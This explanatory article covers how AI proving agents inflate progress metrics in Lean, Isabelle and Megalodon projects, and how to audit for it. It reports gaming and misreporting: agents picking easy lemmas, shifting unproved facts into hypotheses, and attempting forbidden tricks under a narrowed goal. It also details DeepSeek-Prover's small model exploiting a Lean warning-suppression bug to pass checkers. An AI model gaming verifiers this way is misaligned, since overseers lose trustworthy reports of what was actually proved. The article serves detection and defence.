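# How AI Agents Inflate Progress in Formal Theorem Proving, and How to Detect It

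## How a proof assistant tells a finished proof from an unfinished one

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs as code and checking the proofs automatically. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are the large ones, each with a library that took its community years to build. Megalodon, a much smaller system for higher-order set theory, has recently been used to test AI agents. Mathematicians use proof assistants for serious results. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples in Lean, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series and the project on Fermat's Last Theorem.

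Until recently, people wrote nearly all proof assistant code by hand. AI agents, meaning language models that edit files and run commands for hours without supervision, now write a good deal of it. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes an agent that turned much of James Munkres's standard topology textbook into about 130,000 lines of Megalodon code, using a subscription that cost about $100. Hardly anyone can read code at that rate, so the people running such projects track counts of theorems closed, placeholders removed, and benchmark problems solved. Any of these counts can rise while the project's main theorem remains unproved.

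### Statement, proof and kernel

A formal statement specifies a claim in code by naming the objects, listing the hypotheses and giving the conclusion. The proof is a separate piece of code that comes after it. In Lean, a statement is a type, in roughly the programmer's sense of the word, and a proof is an expression (a "term") of that type. To check the proof, Lean checks that the term has that type.

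Lean's developers warn users to distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. The software can check only the first. If someone meant to write "every bounded sequence" but wrote "every constant sequence", the software will accept a correct proof of the second claim, because it has no access to what the user meant.

Proof terms are long and nearly unreadable, so people rarely write them directly. Instead, they write tactics, short commands such as "rewrite with this equation" or "argue by induction on n" that change the goal, which is what remains to be proved. Some tactics take one small step, and others run a large search. Lean's elaborator runs the tactics, fills in everything the user left implicit and produces a fully explicit term. The kernel, the small part of the system that accepts or rejects a finished proof, then checks that term. According to Lean's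 *Elaboration and Compilation*, the kernel is little more than a type checker for the core language. It doesn't solve for missing pieces of an expression, so the elaborator must do that first.

People trust machine-written proofs because the kernel checks them. The Lean reference manual points out that every tactic has to produce a term that the kernel checks, so a bug in a tactic cannot by itself make a false theorem pass. If a language model writes the tactics and misremembers the library, the worst that normally follows is a rejected proof. Rocq (formerly Coq) works the same way. Coq's *proof mode* explains that the proof is the term the tactics build, although users call the list of tactics "the proof", and that the command `Qed` sends this term to the kernel.

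However, the kernel guarantees only that the theorem follows from the axioms, and does not check whether the axioms deserve belief.

### What a placeholder does

In Lean, an axiom is a constant that the kernel accepts without proof. One built-in axiom, `sorryAx`, supplies a term of any type, and therefore a "proof" of any statement. The command `sorry` closes the current goal by inserting `sorryAx`. Lean's *Axioms* says that finished proofs should not contain `sorryAx`, because "it can be used to prove anything". The kernel checks the resulting term and accepts it because it is well typed given the axiom. Lean then warns that the declaration uses `sorry`, but the file builds.

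For example, suppose a file contains a lemma, with no proof, that n(n + 1) is always even. Below it is a theorem that the product of two consecutive numbers is even, which is proved using the lemma.

```lean
theorem product_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n * (n + 1) = 2 * k := by
  sorry

theorem consecutive_even (m n : Nat) (h : m = n + 1) :
    ∃ k, n * m = 2 * k := by
  rw [h]
  exact product_even n

#print axioms consecutive_even
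```

When Lean builds this file it gives one warning, and attaches it to `product_even`. The second theorem draws none. Its text is clean, and its reasoning is correct as far as it goes: replace m by n + 1, then apply the lemma. In an editor it even earns the blue double check mark that Lean puts beside a proved theorem, since that mark takes the results a theorem cites for granted. Only the last line of the file gives the game away, by printing:

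```
'consecutive_even' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other lemmas, so it would show the gap even if forty lemmas stood between the `sorry` and the theorem. This list is the theorem's axiom footprint. A lemma like `product_even`, whose proof is or contains a placeholder, is an admitted lemma.

Lean treats a placeholder the same way whether the missing proof is easy, hard or impossible. The lemma in this example is true, and an undergraduate could prove it in a minute. But if we changed `2 * k` to `2 * k + 1` in both statements, so that both claimed an even number is odd, the build would still succeed, with one warning on the lemma and none on the second theorem.

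A finished theorem in Lean usually has a footprint too, made up of some or all of three standard axioms:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` makes two related elements equal once one passes to the quotient, the construction that glues related elements together.
- `Classical.choice` yields an element of any type that is known to have one.

Ordinary mathematics uses all of these axioms (Lean's proof that every proposition is either true or false depends on them), and nobody treats their presence as a defect. If `sorryAx` is on the list, the proof of the theorem, or of something it depends on, is unfinished. Any unfamiliar name needs checking. It may be an axiom that somebody added to the project, and then the theorem is only as trustworthy as that axiom. It may also mean that the proof relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

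The other systems also have ways to mark a proof as unfinished. In Rocq, `Admitted` abandons the proof and declares the goal an axiom. Isabelle's `sorry`, which its manual calls a "fake proof", works only in interactive sessions or with the `quick_and_dirty` option on, and it leaves a mark on the theorem that the command `thm_oracles` can display. In Megalodon the placeholder is `admit`, and a proof with gaps ends in `Admitted` instead of `Qed`. In the agent experiments reported in *Agent Hunt*, Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban (2026) also blocked `Qed` for any proof that depends on a partly proved result. Under that rule, `consecutive_even` could not have closed as proved, even if its own text contained no placeholder.

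### Drafting with gaps

Placeholders are a legitimate way to outline an argument and check that its steps fit together before working out the details. Mathlib's *Control flow*, part of the documentation for Lean's main mathematical library, recommends `sorry` for this purpose. Urban's instructions to the Megalodon agent similarly tell it to put temporary admits in the branches of a hard proof rather than delete the partial work, and to prefer an admitted theorem to a new axiom, because someone can still prove the admitted theorem later.

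The most thorough use of the method so far is on the same textbook. In *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL*, Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues (2026) required the agent to write every new proof as a skeleton with `sorry` at each step. The agent then built the file to confirm that the skeleton was well formed, and ran sledgehammer, a tool that passes goals to external automated provers, on all the gaps in one batch. It substituted the proofs sledgehammer found, broke the remaining steps into smaller ones, and repeated the process. The researchers adopted this rule out of frustration because the models, left alone, kept inserting powerful automatic tactics on the first attempt, and one careless call could search for minutes without finding a proof.

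In the project's second phase, from 21 March to 3 April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 used this method to reduce the number of placeholders from 51 to zero, completing a development of 806 results in about 85,000 lines. An agent following this method will often add a dozen placeholders before it removes one, so a rising count partway through can mean the work is going well. Letson and colleagues plot the same pattern for the human-led Carleson project, where the count jumped whenever contributors added a new section and then fell as they supplied the proofs.

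Some statements did not match the book even though no placeholders remained. Human reviewers read a snapshot from 31 March and found, among other things, a definition of "topology" that does not require the open sets to lie inside the space, and a "Lemma 23.1" that only unfolds the definition of connectedness, where Munkres proves something with more content. Bryant and colleagues stress that no proved theorem is wrong, because the theorems carry extra hypotheses that make up for the weak definitions. The kernel checked the proofs correctly, but it does not check whether the code matches the textbook.

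The placeholders that projects leave in public code are also a source of real problems. Letson and colleagues collected them from 78 active Lean projects on GitHub and turned each into a task in which an AI prover must write code to fill that one gap. Their January 2026 snapshot holds 5,663 tasks. Some come from tutorials and need a single library lemma, while 1,698, about 30%, come from one Google DeepMind repository of formalised conjectures. Letson and colleagues say they don't know how many of the goals are unprovable as stated. A file containing a `sorry` still compiles, so a successful build doesn't show that a task is done. Their checker therefore also requires that the number of placeholders in the file fall by exactly one and that the goals of the remaining ones stay the same.

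### The agent loop and two senses of "complete"

An agent working on a proof edits the file, builds it, reads the errors and edits again, until it judges that it has finished and reports back. Agents succeed much more often when they can see these errors. On a sample of 1,000 SorryDB tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, solved 15.4% with 32 independent attempts at each task, and 27.1% with at most 16 attempts when it saw the build errors from the previous one. Gemini Flash 3, the only other model that Letson and colleagues ran with this feedback, rose from 20.5% to 27.9%, and to 30.3% when it could also search the library.

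In Urban's project, a script sent the agent the same instruction, to read the rules and carry on, whenever its session had shown no change for 60 seconds. Urban estimates that this happened between 1,000 and 2,000 times in two weeks. A program like this around an agent, called a harness, sets the task, limits the edits, checks the output and records the score. What a harness checks matters more as fewer people read the proofs. Urban's rules required the agent to treat no output from Megalodon as success, but a file containing admits also compiles, so this test could not distinguish a finished proof from a sketch. Fairly late in the project, he added a script that lists every theorem with its status and distinguishes theorems with a gap of their own from those that inherit one from a result they cite.

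Completion can likewise be nominal or genuine. A theorem is nominally complete when the metric in use reports it as complete. Genuine completion requires that the target theorem, the result the run is meant to prove, state what was intended, and that the kernel accept a proof of it that rests only on permitted axioms. In Lean, these are normally the three standard axioms. If a harness counts a theorem as done when the theorem's own text has no `sorry`, then `consecutive_even` is nominally complete, but it is not genuinely complete until someone proves `product_even`. A harness that counted placeholders across the whole file would catch that gap but miss the mislabelled Lemma 23.1.

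How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. In their guide to validating proofs, Lean's developers distinguish honest attempts from malicious ones. An honest attempt is meant to produce a valid proof. It may contain mistakes or use tactics that have bugs, but none of its code is there only to get round the system. A malicious attempt contains code meant to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the machine, and the developers put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this class.

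The label makes sense as a rule about how much to take on trust, though it sounds harsh for the output of a program that may have no motives. A mathematician who leaves a `sorry` wants to find it again later, but an agent under pressure to reach a target may try whatever the checks let through. If the checks overlook admitted lemmas, the agent can pass them by moving a gap into one instead of closing it. Urban saw a mild form of this on 31 December 2025, when he told his agent that its "singular goal" was to finish the proof of Urysohn's lemma with no admits or axioms left. The agent began trying tricks that the standing rules forbade, and he had to tell it to follow the rules. It then finished the proof, about 3,000 lines long, before the end of the year. The Lean developers consider the blue check marks sufficient for honest everyday work. For anything less trusted, they describe a series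 of stricter checks, ending with kernels written independently of Lean's own.

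## Progress counts and how they rise without proof

People who run proving agents for days or weeks mostly track six things: lines of code, theorems stated, theorems with no placeholder in their own text, placeholders remaining, successful builds, and the agent's own account of its work. All six are easy to collect. A run that is going well will improve all of them, but so will a lot of activity that brings the target theorem no closer to being proved.

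| Count | What it measures | What improves it honestly | What improves it without proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | The amount of text | New definitions, statements and proofs | Duplicates, dead ends, generated boilerplate |
| Theorems stated | The number of formal claims | Covering more of the source, or breaking a long proof into lemmas | Stubs, special cases, easy lemmas that nobody needs |
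| Theorems with no placeholder of their own | Proofs with no gap in their own text | Proving the theorem | Proving it from an admitted lemma |
| Placeholders remaining | Gaps that the code marks as gaps | Filling a gap | Deleting the statement, or assuming the missing fact |
| Successful builds | Whether the code type-checks | Fixing the error | Putting a placeholder where the error was, or deleting the code around it |
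| The agent's report | What the agent wrote about its work | Doing the work | Describing it generously |

Benchmark solve counts combine a build with a checking script, so they also inherit whatever the script overlooks.

### Lines and theorems

The amount of text a proof needs depends heavily on the system. The Isabelle version of Munkres's topology textbook by Bryant and colleagues has 85,472 lines and no placeholders. The Megalodon version was about half as long again, and they describe its remaining gaps as "significant". (It also covers exercises, which the Isabelle version mostly leaves out, so the comparison isn't quite fair.)

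The difference can be extreme for single theorems. The Tietze extension theorem lets one extend a continuous real function from a closed subset of a normal space to the whole space. Its main proof takes 10,369 lines in Megalodon and 324 in Isabelle. Much of this gap arises because the Isabelle agent moved most of the argument into helper lemmas, which the 324 lines leave out. The whole section around the theorem takes 3,597 lines. Isabelle's library also supplies a good deal of analysis that the Megalodon agent had to write from scratch.

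The largest line count so far comes from a successful project, in which a team of Claude agents spent 11 days in August 2026 writing a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* gives its size as 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A longer account from Anthropic leaves out generated boilerplate and arrives at about 10.5 million lines. It puts the number of theorems at 29,511, and separately counts roughly 533,000 smaller lemmas that serve only the proof file they appear in. The project therefore contains about 29,500 results or about 560,000, depending on whether those lemmas are included.

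None of these figures is a reason to believe that the theorem is proved. The line count would have looked much the same if the proof of one essential lemma had been a `sorry`. Kevin Buzzard, who runs a separate project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, provides better evidence. He compiled the code and ran Comparator, a tool that checks a proof against a separately stated theorem, and reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post, that "it checks out". The build took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib's, on a 96-core machine.

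Theorem counts have a similar problem because agents can choose what to state. Of the 806 results in the Isabelle topology project, 195 correspond to numbered results in Munkres and the other 611 are helper lemmas, roughly three for each textbook result. Using helper lemmas is good practice because short lemmas are easier to prove and check, but an agent can also raise the count by proving whatever is easy. In the session log for the project's second phase, Bryant and colleagues found 59 instances of the human supervisor telling the agent to stop doing something. Four concerned cherry-picking, including one that began, "Please stop jumping around looking for low hanging fruit".

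### Direct and recursive completion

Counting only theorems that are free of gaps is an obvious improvement, but the two ways of doing this can give very different counts.

A theorem is directly complete if its own text contains no placeholder. It is recursively complete if, in addition, nothing it depends on, directly or indirectly, contains a placeholder. These dependencies can be traced in the project's dependency graph, which has a node for every definition, lemma and theorem, and an arrow from each node to everything its statement or proof cites. In Lean, a theorem is recursively complete if `sorryAx` is not among the axioms it depends on.

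To compute this for a whole project, mark every node that contains a placeholder. Then mark every node that cites a marked one, and repeat until nothing changes. The theorems left unmarked are recursively complete.

Suppose a project has one hard lemma, L, whose proof is a placeholder, and 100 other lemmas whose proofs all cite L but contain no placeholders. Direct completion is 100 of 101, or 99%. Recursive completion is 0 of 101, because L is unproved and every other lemma depends on it.

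Now consider what the agent might do next:

- If it proves L, direct completion rises by one, to 101 of 101, and recursive completion jumps from 0 to 101.
- If it writes another 100 easy lemmas on top of L, direct completion becomes 200 of 201, and recursive completion stays at zero.

Anyone who scores this run by the number of directly complete theorems gives the agent 100 times as much credit for the easy lemmas as for the one result that everything else is waiting for. (Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban later tried bounties that only finished proofs could earn.)

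Padding also inflates recursive completion, although it takes more effort. If the agent adds 101 trivial lemmas unrelated to L, the figure rises from 0 of 101 to 101 of 202, and L is still unproved. The target theorem is the one node whose status matters, so it makes sense to count only the results it depends on.

*Lean Atlas* (2026) describes a tool for this kind of search. It starts from chosen target theorems and collects everything they depend on in a trimmed dependency graph, always including axioms. It has a slightly different purpose, which is to find the declarations in a project whose meaning can affect the target, so that people know what to read. It treats Lean's standard library and Mathlib as a trusted base and does not search inside them. Any recursive count needs a boundary like this, and readers need to know where it is.

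### Placeholders remaining

The placeholder count can fall when nobody has proved anything, and it can rise during honest drafting. A falling count can therefore mislead, although it looks like the most direct evidence of progress because each placeholder marks a known gap.

Suppose the entire proof of a theorem T is one placeholder. An agent works out that T follows from six smaller lemmas, writes that argument in full, and leaves a placeholder in each lemma. This work is honest and often difficult, but it raises the placeholder count from 1 to 6. The agent could instead have deleted the placeholder and added the missing fact to T as a hypothesis, which would have lowered the count to 0 without proving anything.

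| State of the file | Placeholders | Directly complete | Recursively complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| T with one gap | 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| T proved from six admitted lemmas | 6 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Three of the six lemmas proved | 3 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| All six lemmas proved | 0 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Missing fact added to T as a hypothesis | 0 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

The last two rows both have perfect scores. Here is what the last one looks like in Lean for `consecutive_even`, the theorem about the product of two consecutive numbers:

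```lean
theorem consecutive_even (m n : Nat) (h : m = n + 1)
    (hprod : ∃ k, n * (n + 1) = 2 * k) :
    ∃ k, n * m = 2 * k := by
  rw [h]
  exact hprod
```

The admitted lemma is gone, the file builds without a warning, and `sorryAx` no longer appears in the footprint. But the theorem is now conditional on n(n + 1) being even, which was the fact to be proved. Recursive completion doesn't detect this, because the missing fact is now part of the theorem's statement and has no node of its own in the graph.

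A rising count doesn't guarantee good work either. One of the six lemmas might be T under a new name (empty wrapping), or it might be false, in which case the split has made no progress.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (Lu, Deng et al., 2026) records both effects in a real project. The project used FormalFlow, a system in which AI agents work under human supervision, to formalise a theorem from quantum complexity theory in Lean. On 29 April 2026 the code contained one placeholder, in the main theorem. Anyone relying on that count would have thought only one proof remained.

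The project also kept a blueprint, a document that links each claim in the original paper to its Lean declaration and records its status. On the same day, the blueprint listed 283 target declarations, 114 of them unfinished. Of these, 74 had a statement or dependencies that were still unsettled, and the other 40 existed in Lean but did not yet count as fully formalised. The placeholder count stayed at one for 335 commits, through 8 May. By then the blueprint had grown to 672 targets, 292 of them unfinished.

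Many of the missing steps had moved into hypotheses. When an agent could not construct an object that a lemma needed, it could assume the object existed. The lemma then compiled, but anyone who used the lemma had to supply the object. On 8 May the project rejected a change that would have brought the count to zero by adding two unproved hypotheses to the main theorem. Three days later the standing instructions began requiring agents to restore the paper's exact statements, even when this brought a placeholder back.

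During these repairs the count rose from one to a peak of ten. Lu and colleagues think the rise exposed work that had been there all along, which seems right, since the project was later finished. The last placeholder closed on 23 May, when 23 targets were still unfinished. The agents finished those later that day.

The blueprint was the better guide here, but it didn't show steady progress. On 20 May the number of unfinished targets rose from 5 to 26, and over the next three days the total number of targets fell from 668 to 612 as agents audited and merged declarations. While a project is still discovering what it has to prove, the percentage complete can fall because someone has found more to do.

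### Builds, status marks and the agent's report

A successful build shows that the code type-checks. Lu and colleagues began by treating a task as finished when its target theorem compiled, but the pieces did not fit together into the main theorem as expected. One early declaration was meant to produce operators close to a given measurement. Its proof compiled, but it supplied an operator on an unrelated one-dimensional space, which was useless for the next stage of the argument.

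The status marks in a blueprint depend on the tags and dependencies somebody wrote in its text. Many Lean projects use leanblueprint, a tool by Patrick Massot that draws the dependency graph and works out each node's colour from those tags and dependencies. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) explains the colours: dark green for a theorem with a verified proof, green for one whose Lean statement is complete, blue for an item ready for work, and orange for one that isn't.

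According to *LeanArchitect* (2026), leanblueprint can check that every Lean declaration named in the blueprint exists, but it can't keep dependencies and proof status in step with the code. So a node can be green because the proof is finished, or because an agent tagged it as finished too early. Lu and colleagues wrote a script that applies the recursive test to these tags, looking for nodes marked complete that depend, directly or through other results, on unfinished proofs or unapproved axioms.

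Task trackers provide another count of progress. FormalFlow kept its open tasks as issues on GitHub, which shows progress on a parent task as the fraction of its subtasks that are closed. Someone can close a subtask without proving anything. The total can also change during the project. The tracker for the main theorem described five subtasks at the start but had 17 by the end, because the proof needed lemmas that nobody had listed.

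An agent's written summary is the least reliable of these signals because the agent can write anything, though the summary may still be accurate. Readers can easily check it against something the agent didn't write, such as the output of a dependency script.

### A fortnight of topology

Urban's Megalodon run is a useful case because a single agent did nearly all the work and Urban, who supervised it, is candid about what went wrong. The project began on 21 November 2025 on $20-a-month subscriptions, and the agent wrote its first 30,000 lines in about a month. On 22 December Urban automated the prompting and switched to a $200-a-month plan. By 4 January 2026 the project had produced about 160,000 lines, some 130,000 of them since the switch. The well-known $100 figure is the price of half a month on that plan. A tool that prices each model call individually showed running totals of up to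 $2,576.

The agent worked from a file of standing rules, which had reached its 14th version. It could do its tasks in any order, but it should "always progress and produce some more code". Between two consecutive backups, the agent threw away about 9,000 lines, more than a day's work, and described this as "reverting to colleague baseline". After this accident, Urban added a rule requiring the agent to compare the size of each new backup with the previous one and write a justification for any decrease.

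This is a sensible protection against lost work, but it also makes growth the default and means that any shrinkage has to be justified, even though removing duplicates, which was also in the rules, makes a file smaller. The paper lists the file's length after every hundred backups. The length falls only twice over 37 entries, and one of those falls is in the interval that includes the accident.

Early on, the agent occasionally wrote stubs, ad hoc definitions, or special cases where the textbook has a general statement. Urban thinks this is dangerous because an agent has limited context. Once it forgets that a statement was a simplification, it may build on that statement as if it were the real one. He warned the agent about this, and once or twice had it check the file for inaccuracies.

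The agent also tended to choose easy lemmas, often the book's exercises and examples, and could jump around endlessly looking for more. He asked it to keep a status file covering all 39 sections of the textbook so that it wouldn't neglect the later ones, but he reports mixed results.

Narrowing the goal also created a problem, because the agent tried forbidden tricks when Urban ordered it to finish Urysohn's lemma. Urban doesn't say which tricks, but they may have been things the rules explicitly forbade, such as editing the trusted library or adding an axiom identical to the theorem to be proved. On 4 January he gave a similar order for the main step of the Tietze theorem, but repeated the instruction to follow the rules in the same prompt. That worked well, and the agent finished after about 20 hours.

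Before that, the Tietze proof had given the clearest example of a proof getting longer without progress. The textbook argument builds the extended function as an infinite series and needs facts about uniform convergence, but the theorem is in section 35 of Munkres, and complete metric spaces aren't defined until section 43. The agent got stuck here and wrote out the inductive step by hand for 12 terms of the series instead of proving the convergence facts. This could never finish the proof, because the argument needs the limit. The proof grew from 865 lines to 5,408 over 35 backups in almost four hours.

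The agent was writing more than 1,100 lines an hour, compared with an average of under 400 for the whole file over the two weeks. By line count, this was one of its most productive afternoons, but Urban estimates that about 6,000 lines were of no use to the final proof. Eventually the agent found that it had to move the convergence material forward, and then it did the induction properly.

Urban's status script shows both kinds of completion. After every backup, it prints one line for each theorem with the proof's length, its status (proved, admitted or recursively admitted), and the definitions and theorems it cites.

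The script ignores everything before the topology section. That earlier part is Chad Brown's library of set theory and number systems, with most proofs replaced with `admit` to keep the file short. Omitting them was reasonable because they exist elsewhere, but a theorem the script marks as proved is proved only relative to that library.

One reason for writing the script was a suspicion that many theorems depended on a single unproved fact, the completeness of the real numbers, much as they did on the lemma L above. Proving it turned out to be quite feasible, and took the agent 376 lines.

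The paper lists a little over 100 theorems from the run whose proofs are longer than 300 lines and contain no direct or recursive admits. They include Urysohn's lemma, the Urysohn metrization theorem, and the main step of the Tietze extension theorem, from which two standard forms of the theorem follow fairly easily. This is a remarkable amount of topology for $100, but the project contained more than 1,500 lemmas and theorems, and the paper doesn't report how many of them were recursively complete.

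Even this list needs careful reading. Several of its theorems have names ending in `_stub` or `_axiom`, presumably left over from when they were unproved, so a text search for those words would wrongly flag finished work. The list is also somewhat padded, because one result about Cauchy sequences appears twice, with proofs of 563 and 531 lines. The second has the same name with `_early` added.

Urban also had ChatGPT pick 30 major results and assess how well the formal versions matched the book. He warns that its verdicts may be wrong, and at least two are. Munkres proves that a product of finitely many connected spaces is connected, and ChatGPT praised the formal version for its "correct induction on finite products". The formal statement, printed in the paper's appendix, covers only a product of two spaces and involves no induction on the number of factors. ChatGPT also credited the corresponding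 theorem about compact spaces with a "nontrivial induction", but that theorem too covers only two spaces. Bryant and colleagues' human reviewers found the same shortfall in the Isabelle version of the compactness theorem, in a project where every count had reached 100%.

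## Placeholders that the checking script misses

Researchers compare prover models on benchmarks, which are sets of formal statements with a `sorry` in place of each proof. Two of the best known are miniF2F, with 488 problems mostly at the level of school competitions, and PutnamBench, with about 660 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. A script decides which compiled proofs count toward a score such as "49 of 658", and some scripts have counted proofs that contained placeholders. Benchmark scores can therefore be too high, although they look more reliable than the progress counts of a long project because the model didn't choose the problems and Lean compiled every proof.

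### From attempts to a score

A model gets many tries at each problem. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) allowed its largest model up to 8,192 tries at each of the 244 problems in the test half of miniF2F, or up to about two million proofs.

Nobody can read that many proofs, so a server compiles them. *Kimina Lean Server* (Dos Santos, de Saxcé et al., 2025) describes one that keeps a pool of Lean processes running with Mathlib already loaded. It passes each attempt to an idle process and returns Lean's errors and warnings. On 64 processor cores, it checked 9,419 proofs in just under eight minutes. A script then accepts an attempt if it compiled without errors and shows no sign of a placeholder. A problem counts as solved once the script accepts one attempt.

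Under this rule, even a small gap in the script can produce many false passes. If a trick gets past the script once in every thousand attempts, the chance of at least one false pass on a given problem is 3% with 32 attempts, 12% with 128, and 64% with 1,024. On a hard benchmark, where valid proofs are rare, false passes could easily make up a large part of the score.

Checking scripts look for different signs of a placeholder. Some search the attempt for the word `sorry`, some check Lean's warnings, and some have Lean list the axioms the theorem depends on.

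| Where the gap is | Search for `sorry` in the attempt | Lean's warnings for the attempt | Axiom footprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt contains `sorry` | Found | Found | Found |
| The attempt cites an admitted lemma from an imported file | Missed | Missed | Found |
| A tactic in the attempt inserted the placeholder | Missed | Found | Found |
| The same, but Lean dropped the warning and the theorem | Missed | Missed | Lean has no theorem to report on |

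A text search is still worth running. Dos Santos and colleagues found `sorry` in 26 proofs that a large public dataset had marked as complete. But the search can only find placeholders that somebody typed, and some tactics insert placeholders automatically.

One of these is `apply?`, which searches the library for lemmas that fit the current goal. If no lemma finishes the goal, `apply?` lists partial matches and closes the goal with a placeholder. This helps someone working interactively, who can read the suggestions without also getting an error about an unsolved goal. In a finished proof, the placeholder leaves a gap. The word `sorry` doesn't appear in the text, but `sorryAx` normally still appears in the axiom footprint.

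### The DeepSeek proofs of spring 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the end of April 2025 in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model solved 49 of 658 PutnamBench problems, compared with 8 of 644 for the best earlier result in the paper's comparison. Ren and colleagues were surprised to find that the small model, when it wrote proofs without reasoning in words first, solved 13 problems that the larger one had missed, which brought the total to 62. The small model often used functions on cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, while the larger model never did. The paper described this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning".

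The paper's own results contained a sign of a problem. The small model normally did better when it reasoned first. It solved 82.0% of miniF2F's test problems with reasoning and 75.0% without. On ProofNet, a set of problems from undergraduate textbooks, it solved 29.6% with reasoning and 24.7% without. But on PutnamBench it did worse with reasoning, solving 11 problems compared with 23 without.

Readers found the cause in the first days of May, largely in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread that Jiang (2025) had opened on the Lean community's public forum. Wang Jingting pointed out that both of the small model's sample proofs in the appendix used `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing of substance. Marco Dos Santos ran one of them through the Kimina server, which marked it valid only as a proof with `sorry`.

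Auguste Poiroux then checked all of DeepSeek's released miniF2F proofs with Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and at first found nothing wrong. Pietro Monticone noticed that one of them, for an inequality between sums and products, also relied on `apply?`. Poiroux's check had passed it because Lean 4.9.0 didn't report the placeholder. Readers eventually identified three false proofs: this one and the two in the appendix.

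Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the fault. When Lean finds an error in a proof, it often fills the broken spot with a special placeholder. It then suppresses further messages involving that spot, because the original error should already have been reported. In Lean 4.9.0, `apply?` inserted this placeholder without reporting anything. If the proof also contained a certain kind of second error, Lean stopped processing the theorem and suppressed the message that would have explained why. The user saw no error or placeholder warning, and the build succeeded, but Lean had never added the theorem to its output.

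The cardinal functions were a way of causing the second error. Jason Rute, an AI researcher, asked in Jiang's thread why the model didn't use `apply?` everywhere if it closes any goal. The reason is probably that `apply?` normally produced the warning when used on its own. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous DeepSeek prover, said that its checker relied on warning messages and that the new one should do the same. So the model needed to combine `apply?` with the second error, and training that rewards whatever the checker accepts would have reinforced that combination.

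Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, called this a user interface bug and not a soundness bug, because the kernel had never accepted a false theorem. Anyone who tried to use the missing theorem in another proof would have got an error. Lean had in fact restored the messages in version 4.13.0, well before the model's release, but DeepSeek was still testing on 4.9.0. (Zhu found a related case that survived in newer versions, and Lean's developers fixed it within days.)

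That distinction is right, but it would not have helped a researcher who relied on the usual tools. Zhu found that a build set to fail on any warning succeeded, and that lean4checker, which replays stored proofs through the kernel, also reported no errors. Several people had said that DeepSeek should have used lean4checker. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, replied that it would not have been enough, because it doesn't check that the theorem is there. Replay checks only the theorems in the output, and this one was missing.

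Tools that start from a list of expected theorems did catch the fault. On 4.9.0, Rob Lewis's autograder for student homework reported that it couldn't find the declaration. SafeVerify, which compares a submission with a separate file of statements, gave the same result.

The command `#print axioms` also exposed the problem. In Lean 4.9.0, it reported the theorem's name as unknown, but a script that only searches the output for `sorryAx` would count this as a pass. Rute therefore proposed a stricter rule that the command must print a list containing no axioms other than the three standard ones.

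Even then, the footprint should not be the only check. Zhu came across an unrelated bug in Lean 4.19.0, then the newest version, that made `#print axioms` report that certain theorems proved with `sorry` depended on no axioms. Lean did give an error when it compiled those theorems, so a script that also checked for errors would have rejected them.

### What DeepSeek changed

The large model's headline score changed little when its proofs were checked. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, obtained the 49 proofs and reported on 3 June 2025 that all of them had passed SafeVerify. While reading them, he found that two of the benchmark's formal statements were faulty and much easier than the real problems. Correcting those statements lowered the score to 47 of 657, and no proofs were rejected because of placeholders.

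The finding that the small model solved 13 extra problems did not hold up. Ren and colleagues revised their paper that summer. According to Jiang's thread, they acknowledged in the new version that the small model had used the Lean fault to pass several PutnamBench problems, and reported that the larger model's outputs did not show this behaviour.

SafeVerify's pseudonymous developer doubted the second part. The false miniF2F proof had disappeared from the released files, and one category in the table of the large model's results had dropped from 18 of 18 to 17 of 18. This suggests that the large model wrote that proof and therefore used the trick too, though only one of the 439 miniF2F proofs in the original release contained it.

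### An audit of every accepted proof

The problem turned up again in August 2026 in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026), which compares two ways of using a fixed number of attempts. In whole-proof sampling, the model writes 32 or 128 separate proofs of a problem. In tree search, a model proposes intermediate steps in plain English, the prover writes a few full proofs based on each, and the search concentrates on the steps that score best. A step's score combines a language model's rating with the share of its proofs that the Kimina server accepts.

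They tested three provers, including DeepSeek's small model, on miniF2F, PutnamBench and two physics benchmarks. For every proof that compiled, they then added `#print axioms` to the end of the file, compiled it again, and removed the proof from the count if `sorryAx` was among the axioms listed. They used the signs known from 2025, `apply?` and the cardinal functions, only for screening. When a proof contained any of these signs, they also deleted the suspicious part and confirmed that the proof no longer compiled.

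All the removed proofs came from DeepSeek's small model on PutnamBench, which by then had 659 problems. The last column shows how much the reported figure exceeds the audited one.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Reported | After audit | Removed | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| Whole-proof sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 | 69% |
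| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 | 76% |

Between 31% and 44% of the reported solutions were false, and some comparisons were distorted more than these percentages suggest. With 128 attempts instead of 32, whole-proof sampling seemed to solve five more problems, but after the audit the gain was only one. Most of the apparent benefit came from having more chances to produce a false proof that the script accepted.

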